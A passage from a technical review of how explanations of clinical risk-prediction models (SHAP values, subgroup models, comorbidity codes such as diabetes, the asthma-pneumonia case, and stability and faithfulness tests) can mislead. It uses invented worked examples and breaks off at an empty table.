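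The AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.92 across the groups, and smaller models with ten features each scored 0.01 to 0.04 lower. These models mostly beat the severity scores that intensive care units already use. However, Safaei and colleagues don't report how one boosted-tree model trained on all patients would perform in each group, so the gain may come entirely from using boosted trees rather than from splitting patients into groups. They call the top features critical risk factors, but a ranking of model inputs can't establish that. They recommend testing the smaller models on other databases.

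In *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise sepsis in 27 patient groups, based on a standard list of comorbidities. They ranked the ten groups in which a model performed best, including cerebrovascular disease, dementia and psychoses. A high rank means only that a model could separate patients with and without sepsis well in that group. Wu and colleagues state that the ranking does not show that these comorbidities independently raise the risk of sepsis.

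Wu and colleagues also say the list is not an independent statistical comparison, because the same patient can appear in several groups. Red cell distribution width (how much red blood cells vary in size), age and magnesium were often important, but the researchers say SHAP values describe only how the models used these features.

A more basic problem with the sepsis study is that its data could include measurements taken after the admission with sepsis, so some features may be effects of the illness. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the task as classifying past cases rather than early warning. They couldn't check calibration because nobody had kept the predicted risks of individual patients.

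Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting postoperative hypotension*, tested a diabetes-only model more thoroughly. They developed it on 34,012 patients with type 2 diabetes in Wuhan to predict low blood pressure in the recovery room. At a second hospital 300 kilometres away, the unchanged model had an AUROC of 0.82, a specificity of 0.62 and a calibration slope of 0.95, close to the ideal of 1.

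This is good evidence that the model works in patients with diabetes, but it doesn't show that they needed a separate model. None of the model's 13 final features describes diabetes. Feature selection dropped HbA1c, insulin treatment, and a marker for long-standing diabetes or its complications, and kept more general features such as age, blood loss and heart failure. A model trained on all surgical patients might have done just as well, but Gao and colleagues didn't test one.

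### What splitting costs in data

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, of whom 5% died and a fifth have diabetes. A model for all patients would have data on 100 deaths. A model for only the 400 patients with diabetes would have about 20 deaths if they died at the same rate as the others, or about 33 if they died at twice the rate. With 20 deaths, setting aside 30% of the patients for testing would leave about 14 deaths for training and six for testing, and six is too few to measure an AUROC with any precision.

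The effect on explanations is easiest to see for a single yes-or-no feature. The standard error of its effect in log-odds is

√(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of deaths with and without the feature, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of survivors with and without it. If half the patients have the feature, the standard error is about 0.21 with all 2,000 patients and 0.46 with the 400. An effect has to be about twice its standard error to stand out from chance:

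| Question | Standard error | Effect needed to stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature matter across all patients? | 0.21 | Multiplies the odds of death by 1.5 |
| Does it matter among patients with diabetes? | 0.46 | Multiplies them by 2.5 |
| Does its effect differ between patients with and without diabetes? | 0.51 | Multiplies them 2.7 times as much in one group |

Many real risk factors have effects smaller than 2.5, so a diabetes-only model from this hospital would miss some of them and overestimate others by chance. The last row also applies to interaction terms, because a model with interactions has the same data on patients with diabetes. It can, however, use data from the other patients to improve its estimates wherever the effects are similar.

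Liu and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because their outcome was so common that even their smallest subgroup had 1,141 cases. Death after surgery is much rarer. The Singapore surgical data set covers more than 90,000 patients, of whom 539 died and about 3% had insulin-treated diabetes on record. If patients with insulin-treated diabetes died at the same rate as the others, a model for them would have about 16 deaths to learn from.

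### Why contributions from separate models don't compare directly

Separate models usually have separate references. Safaei and colleagues, for example, measured each group's contributions from the average predicted risk in that group, so the same contribution for heart rate is a change from a different starting risk in each. The explanation also leaves out the trait that defines a subgroup, because every patient in the subgroup has it, just as diabetes contributed 0 when the reference patient also had diabetes.

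The scale can also exaggerate differences. Suppose a team splits the invented model of diabetes, kidney disease and age over 75 into one model for patients with diabetes and one for patients without, and together they reproduce its predictions exactly. For a patient over 75 with kidney disease, compared with a younger patient without it, kidney disease contributes about 2.5 times as much in the diabetes model (21 percentage points) as in the other (8.5 points). In log-odds, the contributions are 1.34 and 0.88, a ratio of 1.5. Much of the apparent difference arises because the patient with diabetes starts from a higher risk.

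Another weakness of rankings is that a feature's average contribution depends on how much the feature varies. If each year of age adds 0.05 to the log-odds and patients are on average 12 years from the mean age, the average size of age's contribution is 0.6. In a subgroup where patients are on average only five years from the mean, it is 0.25, even though each year of age has the same effect. This may partly explain why, in the diabetic kidney disease results, age ranked first in all three subgroups under 65 but was missing from the top ten in both elderly subgroups.

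Comparing the two models is fairer when both are applied to the same patients, using the same reference and scale. These patients should have combinations of features that are common in both groups. Otherwise, one of the models will have to extrapolate beyond its training data.

### Testing whether two rankings really differ

Even if features predict the outcome in the same way in two groups, models trained on different patients will rank them somewhat differently by chance. Liu and colleagues, Safaei and colleagues, and Zhao and Luo describe differences in rankings without testing whether those differences are larger than chance would produce.

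A quick check is to split one subgroup randomly into halves, train a model on each and compare the rankings. If the two halves differ as much as two subgroups of the same size do, the difference between the subgroups is no evidence of anything. A more complete test uses simulated outcomes:

1. Train one model on all patients, with diabetes as a feature but no interactions between diabetes and other features.
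2. Give each real patient a simulated outcome based on that model. A patient with a predicted risk of 8% has an 8% chance of a simulated death.
3. Train the two subgroup models on the simulated outcomes and measure how much their rankings differ.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the difference is at least as large as in the real data.

In the simulations, each feature has the same effect on the log-odds in both groups, so rankings can differ only through chance and the mix of patients. If ten of the 1,000 simulations produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the real difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but if 300 do, it needs little further explanation. When a tree or clustering method has chosen the subgroups, each simulation has to repeat that step, because searching for subgroups tends to find ones that look different.

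The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks and *n* is the number of features. Gao and colleagues used it to compare elective with emergency surgery, explaining the same model in both groups, and found a correlation of 0.89 with a p-value below 0.001. That p-value rules out two unrelated rankings, which nobody would expect from one model. It doesn't show whether the remaining differences are due to chance. If the comparison covered all 13 features, a correlation of 0.89 would allow two features four places apart to swap positions and four pairs of neighbours to swap as well.

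Liu and colleagues calculated p-values by applying a t-test to results from 25 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the test patients. A t-test is unsuitable here because the spread of bootstrap results already measures the uncertainty. The test divides that spread by the square root of 25, which makes the results look about five times more certain than they are.

If the team cares about one feature in particular, it is simpler to name that feature in advance and test its interaction term.

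### Diabetes in cardiovascular risk scores

Some developers of cardiovascular risk scores have built a separate model for people with diabetes, and others have not. In Europe, SCORE2 estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. It is recommended for people without diabetes, as Carinci, Pennells and colleagues (2022) note in *Validation of cardiovascular risk prediction in Type 2 diabetes through federated cohorts*. People with type 2 diabetes have a separate model. *SCORE2-Diabetes* describes how its developers extended SCORE2 with data on 229,460 people with the condition, 43,706 of whom had a cardiovascular event. With so many events, the shortage of data that a single hospital faces is hardly a problem. Liu and colleagues similarly built their subgroup models on a general one.

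The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations are separate for men and women but cover people with and without diabetes together. According to *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, diabetes status is one input alongside age, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, smoking and medication, and an expanded version adds HbA1c.

PREVENT and SCORE2-Diabetes support different explanations. With PREVENT, a doctor can change diabetes from "yes" to "no" and see how far the predicted risk falls. SCORE2-Diabetes doesn't allow this comparison, but it includes the age at which the patient developed diabetes, HbA1c and kidney function, so it can distinguish between patients who all have diabetes. Comparing the two scores can't show which design predicts better, because they come from different populations and PREVENT's main outcome includes heart failure.

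For example, in a European region of moderate risk, the model estimates an 11% risk for a 60-year-old male non-smoker with newly diagnosed, fairly well-controlled diabetes and normal kidney function. It estimates 17% for a similar man who has had diabetes for ten years and has higher HbA1c and weaker kidney function. The extra 6 percentage points come from all three differences together, and an explanation of the second man's risk would still have to divide those points among the three.

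## Reading diabetes and other comorbidities in an explanation

Some models give diabetes a negative contribution, as if having it protected the patient. The negative sign can come from chance, or from the way a hospital records, admits and treats people with a known illness. It doesn't imply that the model is broken or that this patient's diabetes is harmless, but a clinician may conclude either, because diabetes damages blood vessels, kidneys and nerves. Other comorbidities cause the same confusion.

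### The diabetes cluster in the schizophrenia study

In the heat map for their logistic regression, Banerjee and colleagues marked a small group of patients who, they wrote, had a low predicted risk of death despite having diabetes. They called this counter-intuitive. But the regression had no interaction terms, so diabetes shifted everyone's log-odds equally, as they note, and couldn't lower the risk for one group alone.

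In percentage points, an invented weight of −0.3 for diabetes gives these contrasts:

| Predicted risk without diabetes | With diabetes | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.2% | −0.8 |
| 20% | 15.6% | −4.4 |
| 50% | 42.6% | −7.4 |

Most patients in the study survived, so their predicted risks were probably low and their cells were probably pale. A visibly blue patch in the diabetes column would then mark people whose age or other illnesses put them at unusually high risk, which is nearly the opposite of what the caption describes.

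If the weight was positive, the diabetes column can't contain any decreases. The arrow could then only refer to patients whose predicted risk was low despite diabetes, perhaps because they were young. That would be unsurprising, and a reader couldn't confirm it from the map, which shows neither the predicted risks nor which patients have diabetes.

An interaction term can reverse a feature's effect between groups. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, which has an interaction term for age and cancer, the risk score rises with age in patients without cancer but falls with age in those with cancer, from a peak in the youngest adults. This is probably because childhood cancers differ from those of later life.

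The sign of the diabetes weight may also be due to chance. Banerjee and colleagues report that their patients died 7.4 times as often as the general population would at the same ages, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.5 to 9.2. Their formula for that interval implies about 60 deaths among the 1,706 patients, and so about 30 in the half used to train the model. The regression had to estimate weights for 21 features from those 30 deaths. If a tenth of the training patients had diabetes, only about three of the deaths would be expected among them if diabetes made no difference, and diabetes would have to more than triple the odds of death to be distinguishable from chance. Diabetes is not among the five features that Banerjee and colleagues single out as associated with death in this regression (age, delirium, alcohol or drug abuse, antidepressants and second-generation antipsychotics).

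### What "diabetes: yes" means in a record

In the schizophrenia study, a patient counted as diabetic if the record contained a diagnosis code for diabetes or if software found any mention of metformin or insulin in the doctors' free text. This finds patients whose diabetes nobody coded, but it can also include people who don't have the disease. Doctors sometimes prescribe metformin to limit weight gain from antipsychotics, and a note may mention insulin because a patient's mother takes it. If many of the patients counted as diabetic were younger people whose doctors were watching their weight, diabetes could look harmless.

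Patients who lived longer also had more time to acquire a diagnosis code or a mention of a drug. Suppose diabetes has no effect on survival and 20% of patients have it, whether they live or die. Each year, an unrecorded case has a 30% chance of being recorded. Among patients who die after one year, 6% have diabetes on record. Among those still alive after five years, 17% do. In a regression on these records, diabetes would appear to cut the odds of death by about two-thirds. The usual fix is to count only what was in the record on the day the prediction starts.

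Other studies define diabetes differently. Hossain and colleagues counted any survey participant whose HbA1c or fasting glucose was above a threshold, even those who had never been told they had diabetes. *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) required at least two visits with a code for type 2 diabetes, and more visits for that type than for any other. The Singapore surgical model included only diabetes treated with insulin, which tends to be more advanced. The contribution of diabetes in one of these models provides little information about a patient who would count as diabetic only under another definition.

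### Diagnoses missing from the sickest patients' records

Hospitals often leave chronic conditions out of the records of their sickest patients. A coder may omit diabetes when a patient dies of septic shock after two days, because there are so many urgent diagnoses to list, but record it for a patient who comes in for a routine operation and has few other diagnoses. Iezzoni and colleagues (1992), in *Comorbidities, Complications, and Coding Bias*, found that several chronic conditions seemed to lower the risk of dying in hospital, and gave this undercoding as the likely reason.

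An invented hospital with 10,000 patients shows how it works. Diabetes raises the death rate from 5% to 6%, but coders record it for 65% of the diabetic patients who survive and only 40% of those who die:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes | 2,000 | 120 | 6.0% |
| Does not have diabetes | 8,000 | 400 | 5.0% |
| Diabetes coded | 1,270 | 48 | 3.8% |
| Diabetes not coded | 8,730 | 472 | 5.4% |

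A model trained on the codes would associate diabetes with a lower risk of death, because coders missed diabetes more often in patients who died than in survivors. If they had missed the same share of cases in both groups, the death rate would still be 6% among patients coded as diabetic, and it would be 5.1% among the rest. Diabetes would look slightly less dangerous than it is, but it would still be associated with a higher risk of death.

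There is good evidence that coders miss many cases of diabetes. *Are there sex differences in the effect of type 2 diabetes*, a study of heart attacks in Spain, cites two checks of the national discharge data in which the codes identified 55% and 64% of patients with diabetes. About 97% of patients without diabetes correctly had no code for it. An analyst would need to know whether coders missed more cases among patients who died, which can't be determined from these figures.

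Payment and recording rules also affect coding. *Impact of type 2 diabetes mellitus on in-hospital outcomes*, which uses German hospital data, warns that staff may be less careful about recording diagnoses that don't raise the hospital's payment. *Concordance between administrative health data and medical records for diabetes status* notes that hospitals often don't have to record comorbidities at every admission, and that searching a patient's earlier admissions finds more diabetes. This search helps most with people who have been in hospital before, so it can introduce another bias.

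Some codes have the opposite problem. *A risk-model for hospital mortality among patients with severe sepsis* notes that German codes don't distinguish conditions present on admission from those that began in hospital. Diabetes rarely begins during a hospital stay, but kidney failure often does. A model trained on such codes may treat a complication of the fatal illness as a comorbidity and give it a very large positive contribution.

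Coding errors distort predictions for individual patients more than they distort hospital averages. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared coded risk factors with a review of the patients' charts. For a typical risk factor, the codes identified 53% of the patients who had it, ranging from 0.9% for peptic ulcer to 96% for an earlier organ transplant. Patients' predicted risks of death calculated from the codes had a correlation of only 0.54 with those calculated from the charts, while the correlation for hospitals' risk-adjusted mortality was 0.91. Errors partly cancel out over hundreds of patients, but a patient-level explanation depends on one patient's codes.

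### Asthma and pneumonia

A diagnosis can also look protective because staff take it seriously. The best-known case comes from the 1990s pneumonia project that Caruana and colleagues describe. Its aim was to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Outpatient care would save money and spare low-risk patients the infections caught in hospital. About 11% of the patients in the data later used for the GAM died.

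On one of the project's data sets, the neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still rejected the neural networks after finding the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The rule arose because patients with asthma went straight to intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account, adds that the other patients may not always have reached care as quickly.

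The rule was therefore true of patients who received the usual care, but the project planned to use its predictions to change that care. Suppose 5 of every 100 patients with asthma die when they go to intensive care, but 20 would die at home, and 11 of every 100 other patients die. A model would correctly predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma and rank them below the others. Using that ranking to decide who is treated at home would send patients with asthma home, where four times as many would die.

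Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the danger. Those patients received the same care, so a model that rates asthma as protective predicts their outcomes better than one that doesn't. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) makes this point and says the model would suit a health insurer, which needs to know what will happen under existing care. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Caruana also lists heart disease and obstructed airways among the conditions that seemed to lower the risk.

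Caruana and colleagues mention several possible repairs, and none of them recovers the number a doctor would want:

- **Leave out patients with asthma and retrain.** The model then treats a patient with asthma like anyone else with the same test results. It has no evidence that this is right.
- **Remove the asthma feature and retrain.** Related features, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, can take over part of the same pattern.
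- **Record every patient with asthma as having died.** This makes the model cautious, but it confuses intensive treatment with death and would give absurdly high risks.
- **Change the weight by hand.** In a logistic regression or a GAM, an expert can set the asthma term to zero or to a positive value. The value has to come from medical judgement, because the data contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment.

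The project went ahead with readable models such as logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let the team change its weight. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as an example of what might still have been hidden in the neural network. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, which would make pregnancy look protective.

Something similar could happen with diabetes. Surgical teams often schedule patients with diabetes first in the day, check their glucose repeatedly and call a specialist early. If this care prevents deaths, a model may give diabetes a contribution that is near zero or negative. That contribution would describe the model correctly, but it would not be a good reason to stop checking glucose.

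### Who gets into the data

Even without extra treatment, diabetes can look protective if it affects who becomes a patient. For example, a hospital might admit everyone with a severe infection, but admit people with a mild infection only if they have diabetes. Suppose 10% of patients with severe infections die and 1% of those with mild infections die, regardless of diabetes. All the patients without diabetes have severe infections, so 10% of them die. If 100 patients with diabetes have severe infections and 200 have mild ones, 12 of the 300 die, or 4%. Diabetes seems to cut the risk of death by more than half, although it doesn't change any patient's risk.

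A good measure of severity among the features would solve this problem, because the model could then compare cases of similar severity. When patient records contain only rough measures, as they often do, the diabetes feature partly indicates that the patient was admitted as a precaution.

The schizophrenia study had a filter of this kind. Its data came from a specialist mental health service, and Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the service may treat only the most severely ill patients and that its records may lack risk factors that family doctors had coded. The patients whose diabetes was recorded may have been those with the most attentive medical care.

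### When kidney disease or glucose takes the credit

Much of the harm from diabetes comes through other conditions, which many models include as separate features. Suppose kidney disease raises the risk of death from 4% to 10%, and diabetes has no effect except that 40% of people with diabetes have kidney disease, compared with 20% of other people. The average risk is then 6.4% for patients with diabetes and 5.2% for the others. A model that includes both conditions will give diabetes a contrast of zero, because switching it off leaves the kidney disease in place. The zero correctly describes the model, but it doesn't mean that diabetes is harmless, because diabetes helps to cause kidney disease. This causal link distinguishes the two conditions from the correlated features discussed earlier, which merely carried the same information.

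The contribution of diabetes can even be negative. A glucose level twice the normal value is common in people with diabetes, but in someone without diabetes it often reflects the stress of a severe illness. A model that uses both features may therefore learn that, at the same high glucose, a patient with diabetes is at lower risk than one without it. For the patient with diabetes, it then gives glucose a large positive contribution and diabetes a smaller negative one. The two contributions need to be read together, and a display that shows only the negative one will mislead readers.

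The pneumonia model includes diabetes, glucose, and a count of the patient's other diseases. Switching off diabetes without changing the count describes a patient who has some unnamed illness instead of diabetes. In the schizophrenia study, mentions of statins or aspirin counted as cardiovascular disease, and many people with diabetes take these drugs. The weight for diabetes is therefore based on comparing patients with the same cardiovascular status, so the cardiovascular feature already captures part of the risk from diabetes. *Generating Complex Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Models* describes a similar chain, in which second-generation antipsychotics may lead to cardiovascular disease, which doctors then treat with diuretics.

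### What other models report about diabetes

In one of seven models predicting death in hospital after a hip fracture, having diabetes lowered the predicted risk and not having it raised the risk. This model was a single decision tree, and the effect was measured with SHAP values. Wang (2025), in *Naïve Bayes is an interpretable and predictive machine learning algorithm*, trained all seven models on 3,625 patients aged 65 or over at a hospital in Canberra, of whom 482 had type 2 diabetes and 189 died.

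There is little reason to trust the tree, because its AUROC fell from 0.70 in training to 0.62 in testing, while the four best models scored between 0.68 and 0.70 in testing. The other odd sign that Wang reports came from a neural network in which high blood pressure seemed to protect patients, and that network's AUROC fell even further, from 0.83 to 0.62. Both models had probably learned chance patterns in the training data. If diabetes made no difference, about 25 of the 189 deaths would be among patients who had it. With so few deaths, diabetes would have to multiply the odds of death by about 1.5 for its effect to be distinguishable from chance, so we can't rule out moderate harm or a moderate benefit.

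Chronic kidney disease, which 40% of the patients had, ranked near the top in most of the models. In the logistic regression, it doubled the odds of death. Diabetes presumably caused some of these patients' kidney disease, so the kidney feature may reflect part of the effect of diabetes.

A comorbidity's association with death can look much weaker once a model includes related conditions. In Wang's data, coronary artery disease was 62% more common among patients who died than among survivors, which works out at about 2.2 times the odds of death. In the logistic regression, which also included earlier heart attacks, irregular heartbeat and kidney disease, the odds ratio was 1.37. Part of the drop may come from the regression shrinking its weights, but some of it is probably risk that the model assigned to the related conditions.

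The model of Chari and colleagues predicts whether people aged 19 to 64 will be diagnosed with chronic kidney disease within 360 days of their first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. Diabetes can't explain any difference between these patients because they all have it. The model uses only age group, sex and earlier diagnoses. Among 20 typical high-risk patients, 17 had a disease of the circulatory system and 15 were at least 55.

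Four clinicians looked at SHAP explanations for some of these patients. One asked how a skull fracture could raise the risk of kidney disease, and there was also a question about the link with respiratory disorders. Perhaps people who go to hospital with a fracture have blood tests that reveal kidney disease they already had. Chari and colleagues note that most Americans with chronic kidney disease don't know they have it, so a model that predicts diagnoses partly predicts who gets tested. The clinicians also wanted to know how long the patient had had diabetes, how HbA1c had changed and how well the kidneys were filtering. The model had none of this information, which probably matters more than most of the diagnoses in the explanation.

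In other illnesses, diabetes goes with a much higher risk. *Infective endocarditis according to type 2 diabetes mellitus status* cites a comparison of patients with this infection of the heart's lining, in which 3.4% of those with normal glucose died in hospital, 12.6% of those with prediabetes and 17.9% of those with diabetes. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of death were 3.4 times as high with diabetes, although the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 7.8. The death rate for prediabetes fell in between, as one would expect if glucose or something closely tied to it mattered. A reviewer therefore can't check a model against a single correct contribution for diabetes, because the contribution depends on the illness, the outcome and the other features.

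### Checking a suspicious sign

When a comorbidity seems to protect patients, an analyst can look for the cause in five steps:

1. **Count the patients.** Find out how many training patients had the condition and how many of them had the outcome. If none of 30 patients with diabetes died, their true death rate could still be nearly 10%. For a combination of conditions, count the patients who have all of them.
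2. **Inspect the records.** Read a sample of charts from patients with the code to see whether they have the disease and when somebody recorded it. Then read charts from patients who died without the code, and look for diabetes drugs or a high HbA1c. Only this second sample can reveal undercoding.
3. **Refit without the feature.** If predictions for patients with diabetes barely change, other features carry the same information. It is also worth putting diabetes back and removing glucose and kidney disease instead. If the contribution of diabetes then becomes positive, its negative sign was a correction to those features.
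4. **Stratify.** Compare death rates with and without diabetes among patients of similar age, kidney function and severity of illness. In the invented hospital that admits mild infections as a precaution, the apparent benefit disappears as soon as the analyst separates mild from severe cases.
5. **Ask what care the patients received.** Look for earlier admission, intensive care, closer monitoring or specialist visits. Much of this is missing from the features, so the analyst should also ask the staff who treated them.

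Counting comes first because it is quick and often answers the question. Stratifying soon leaves too few patients in each group. For example, 25 deaths divided among four age groups and two levels of kidney function leave about three per group. A penalised model is then a better choice than a search for explanations.

As another check for rare features, Banerjee and colleagues suggest adding artificial patients who make a feature even more imbalanced and seeing how the heat map changes. This can show that an imbalance can produce a strange patch of colour, but not that it produced the patch in question.

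The fix depends on the cause. Better records correct undercoding, and an earlier cut-off date corrects for diagnoses that accumulate with survival. If the cause is extra care, the data may be accurate, and the team has to judge whether anyone will use the prediction to withhold that care. If the negative sign remains after every check, it may reflect something real, but a new study on other patients should confirm it before anyone relies on it.

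### The removal of 539 survivors

*Generating Complex Explanations for Artificial Intelligence Models* removed the 539 surviving patients who had both attempted suicide and taken second-generation antipsychotics, a combination that had seemed to lower the risk of death. When retrained on the remaining 1,167 patients, its logistic regression gave suicide attempts a positive weight.

A figure caption in the study describes the removed patients as having died. This must be a mistake, because only about 60 patients in the study appear to have died, and removing deaths would have made suicide attempts look even safer.

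Deleting only survivors made this result close to inevitable. In a simple comparison of two groups, if *s* patients with a suicide attempt survived and the analyst removes *r* of them, the odds ratio for death is multiplied by

*s* / (*s* − *r*).

The study doesn't report the full breakdown, but invented numbers of the right size show how strong the effect is. Suppose 700 patients had attempted suicide, of whom 20 died, and 40 of the other 1,006 died:

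| Patients in the analysis | Death rate with an attempt | Death rate without | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,706 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 0.71 |
| Without the 539 survivors | 12.4% | 4.0% | 3.4 |

The factor here is 680 / 141, or 4.8. It would be the same whether suicide attempts truly protected people, good care after the attempt did, or the pattern was a recording error. Consistent with this, the study reports a new log-odds ratio for suicide attempts of greater than 1, which, taken literally, means that an attempt multiplies the odds of death by more than 2.7. Correcting a false pattern should bring the weight back towards zero, but this correction moved it far past zero.

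The 539 patients were also about a third of all the survivors in the study, so the pattern wasn't a quirk of a few odd records. The test shows that the apparent protection depended on these survivors being in the data, but it doesn't show that the pattern was false.

A fairer version would remove everyone with both traits, including those who died. If 14 of the 20 deaths in the invented example were among patients who also took the antipsychotics, 147 patients with a suicide attempt would remain, six of whom died. That is a death rate of 4.1%, almost the same as the 4.0% among patients without an attempt. This would show that the association existed only among patients on these drugs, and the method would not have guaranteed that result. To find out why, the analyst would still need the dates of the attempts and prescriptions, and a record of the care that followed.

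## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and repeatable

A test of an explanation is useful only if the explanation could fail it, and there was hardly any chance of that when 539 survivors were deleted from the schizophrenia data. A test also has to address one question at a time, because an explanation can be faithful, stable or plausible without having the other two properties. It is faithful if it matches what the model computed, stable if it changes little when the data, the training run or the method changes slightly, and plausible if it agrees with medical knowledge.

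### Why agreement with medicine is not enough

If a program ignored the model and printed "age, kidney disease, heart failure" for every surgical patient, most clinicians would find the explanation plausible. The protective effect of asthma in the pneumonia model was faithful even though it was implausible. Reviewers who accept only plausible explanations will reject the ones that reveal faults in the model.

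People can also easily find a medical explanation for almost any contribution. Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, trained a neural network on 233 patients to classify whether their diabetes was in remission after weight-loss surgery. Weight regain was the top feature, and they treated its fit with known physiology as a way of validating the model. For one patient, an HbA1c of 5.5% lowered the predicted chance of remission, which they attributed to "persisting hyperglycemia". But 5.5% is a normal value, well below the study's 6.5% limit for remission.

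The same patient's diagram starts from an average prediction of 38.5%, although 63% of the patients were in remission and 37% were not. The network may have been predicting non-remission, in which case the paper has reversed the direction of every feature's contribution. An unrepresentative reference group could also explain the mismatch. A quick comparison of the average prediction with the actual outcome rate would have revealed the problem.

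### Altering the top-ranked features

The most common test of faithfulness changes the features that the explanation ranks highest and leaves the model alone:

1. List the features that raised the patient's predicted risk, largest contribution first.
2. Replace the first one with a value from a reference patient, run the model again and record the new risk.
3. Continue down the list, keeping the earlier replacements.
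4. Do the same with the features in random order, and repeat the whole test for many patients.

If the explanation is faithful, the predicted risk should fall faster when features are replaced in the explanation's order than when they are replaced in random order. But a correct explanation can fail this test if two features carry the same information, because replacing only one of them may change nothing. The replacements can also produce impossible patients, and the test favours methods that use the same reference values as it does.

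Some researchers remove a feature and retrain the model. This shows how much the feature adds for patients in general when the new model can use the others, but it can't show whether an explanation described the old model. When Algeffari and colleagues removed weight regain and retrained, the AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.834. Removing meal frequency lowered it by less than 0.012, although meal frequency had the largest contribution for the patient with the HbA1c of 5.5%. These results don't conflict, because a feature can contribute a lot to one patient's prediction and still add little to the model's performance across patients. The test set had only 23 patients, so the drop for weight regain amounts to about seven more pairs of patients ranked in the wrong order.

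Features ranked lowest by an explanation also need testing. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example of a model with two features, where the real data lie on a ring. The first feature has a SHAP value of 0 everywhere on the ring, yet the predictions clearly depend on it. This happens because SHAP also runs the model on feature combinations off the ring, where the predictions can cancel the effect.

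Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately and calculate SHAP values for the shuffled records. They prove that dropping a feature will have little effect on the predictions if its average contribution across the shuffled records is small. This matters to anyone who uses SHAP to decide which features to drop from a model, as Yan and Tsaftaris did for their model of falls. They had some protection because they also measured how well the smaller model predicted.

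### Simulated patients with known drivers

In a simulation, the researcher knows which features affect the risk. For example, the researcher writes a formula that uses only age and creatinine, adds 18 irrelevant features, generates patients, trains a model and checks whether the explanation picks out age and creatinine. If it doesn't, either the explanation is wrong or the model never learned the formula. Applying the explanation method directly to the formula, instead of to a trained model, separates these possibilities. Simulated features are usually much tidier than hospital records, so a method that passes may still fail on real patients.

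The researcher also has to decide what counts as a driver. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which the first feature affects the second, the second affects the third, and only the third acts directly on the outcome. Once a model has the third feature, the other two add nothing. Yet SHAP, which averages over all six orders in which the features can be added, gives the first feature 11% of the explained variation, the second 28% and the third 61%. In a hospital, the chain might run from diabetes to kidney disease to high potassium. Whether the 11% for diabetes counts as an error depends on whether the researcher wants to credit diabetes for its consequences or include only the last step.

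### Antipsychotics in the second data split

Banerjee and colleagues published heat maps of their random forest from two random splits of the same 1,706 patients with schizophrenia. Second-generation antipsychotics lowered the predicted risk of death for a group of patients in the first split but raised it in the second. The logistic regression and a survival analysis both linked these drugs to lower mortality.

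Both maps can be faithful. Each cell is a contrast computed by running the model directly, so each map correctly describes its own forest. The forests differed because they were trained on different patients, even though two random halves of a data set share about half their members. Each training half had only about 30 deaths, so a few deaths among patients on these drugs could plausibly have reversed the sign.

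The AUROC had a narrow confidence interval, so the disagreement between the two heat maps could not be detected from it. A clinician might feel reassured about prescribing the drugs after seeing only the first map, but might hesitate after seeing only the second. Banerjee and colleagues call the reproducibility of their heat maps a limitation and want to repeat the work with more patients from elsewhere. They could also have counted how many of their ten existing splits gave each sign, since two maps with opposite signs could come from a nine-to-one division or an even one.

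### Refitting the model and reporting the result

An explanation can change for several reasons, and it helps to test them in order. The first check keeps the model and the patient fixed and repeats only the explanation, with a new random seed or new reference patients. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) does this with five different samples of 100 reference cases, and one of its data sets is about diabetes. The second check retrains the model on the same patients with a new seed, and the third retrains it on bootstrap samples.

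A noisy explanation method can look robust if its run-to-run variation isn't measured first. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped ages into ranges while keeping the classifier fixed. The SHAP value for age changed by more than its normal run-to-run variation in all six conditions, while the LIME value did so in only two. This doesn't make LIME more robust, because its results were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run than SHAP's, which made changes harder to detect.

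Clinical studies increasingly report stability, but they don't all measure the same thing. *A Machine Learning Approach for Predicting 30-Day Hospital Readmission*, which covers patients with diabetes, retrains its model on 100 bootstrap samples and counts how often each feature reaches the top ten. *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia* is stricter, requiring a feature to reach the top ten in at least 90% of samples and keep the same direction in at least 85%, with the size of its contribution varying by less than 30%. The five leading features passed easily, but the procedure as described recalculates SHAP values for the chosen model on each sample. If the model was not retrained, those features were almost certain to pass.

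*Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, a study of fracture surgery, has the best design for individual patients. It trains 50 models and explains each patient's prediction using only the ten that were not trained on that patient. It then averages the ten explanations, although their spread would be just as informative. Each model is trained on 80% of the same group of patients, so the spread would still understate how much the explanations might change with a new group.

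For a single patient, the result can fit in a small table. This one is invented, for a woman awaiting bowel surgery:

| Feature | Contribution in the model in use | Middle 90 of 100 refits | Refits with the feature in the top three and the same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
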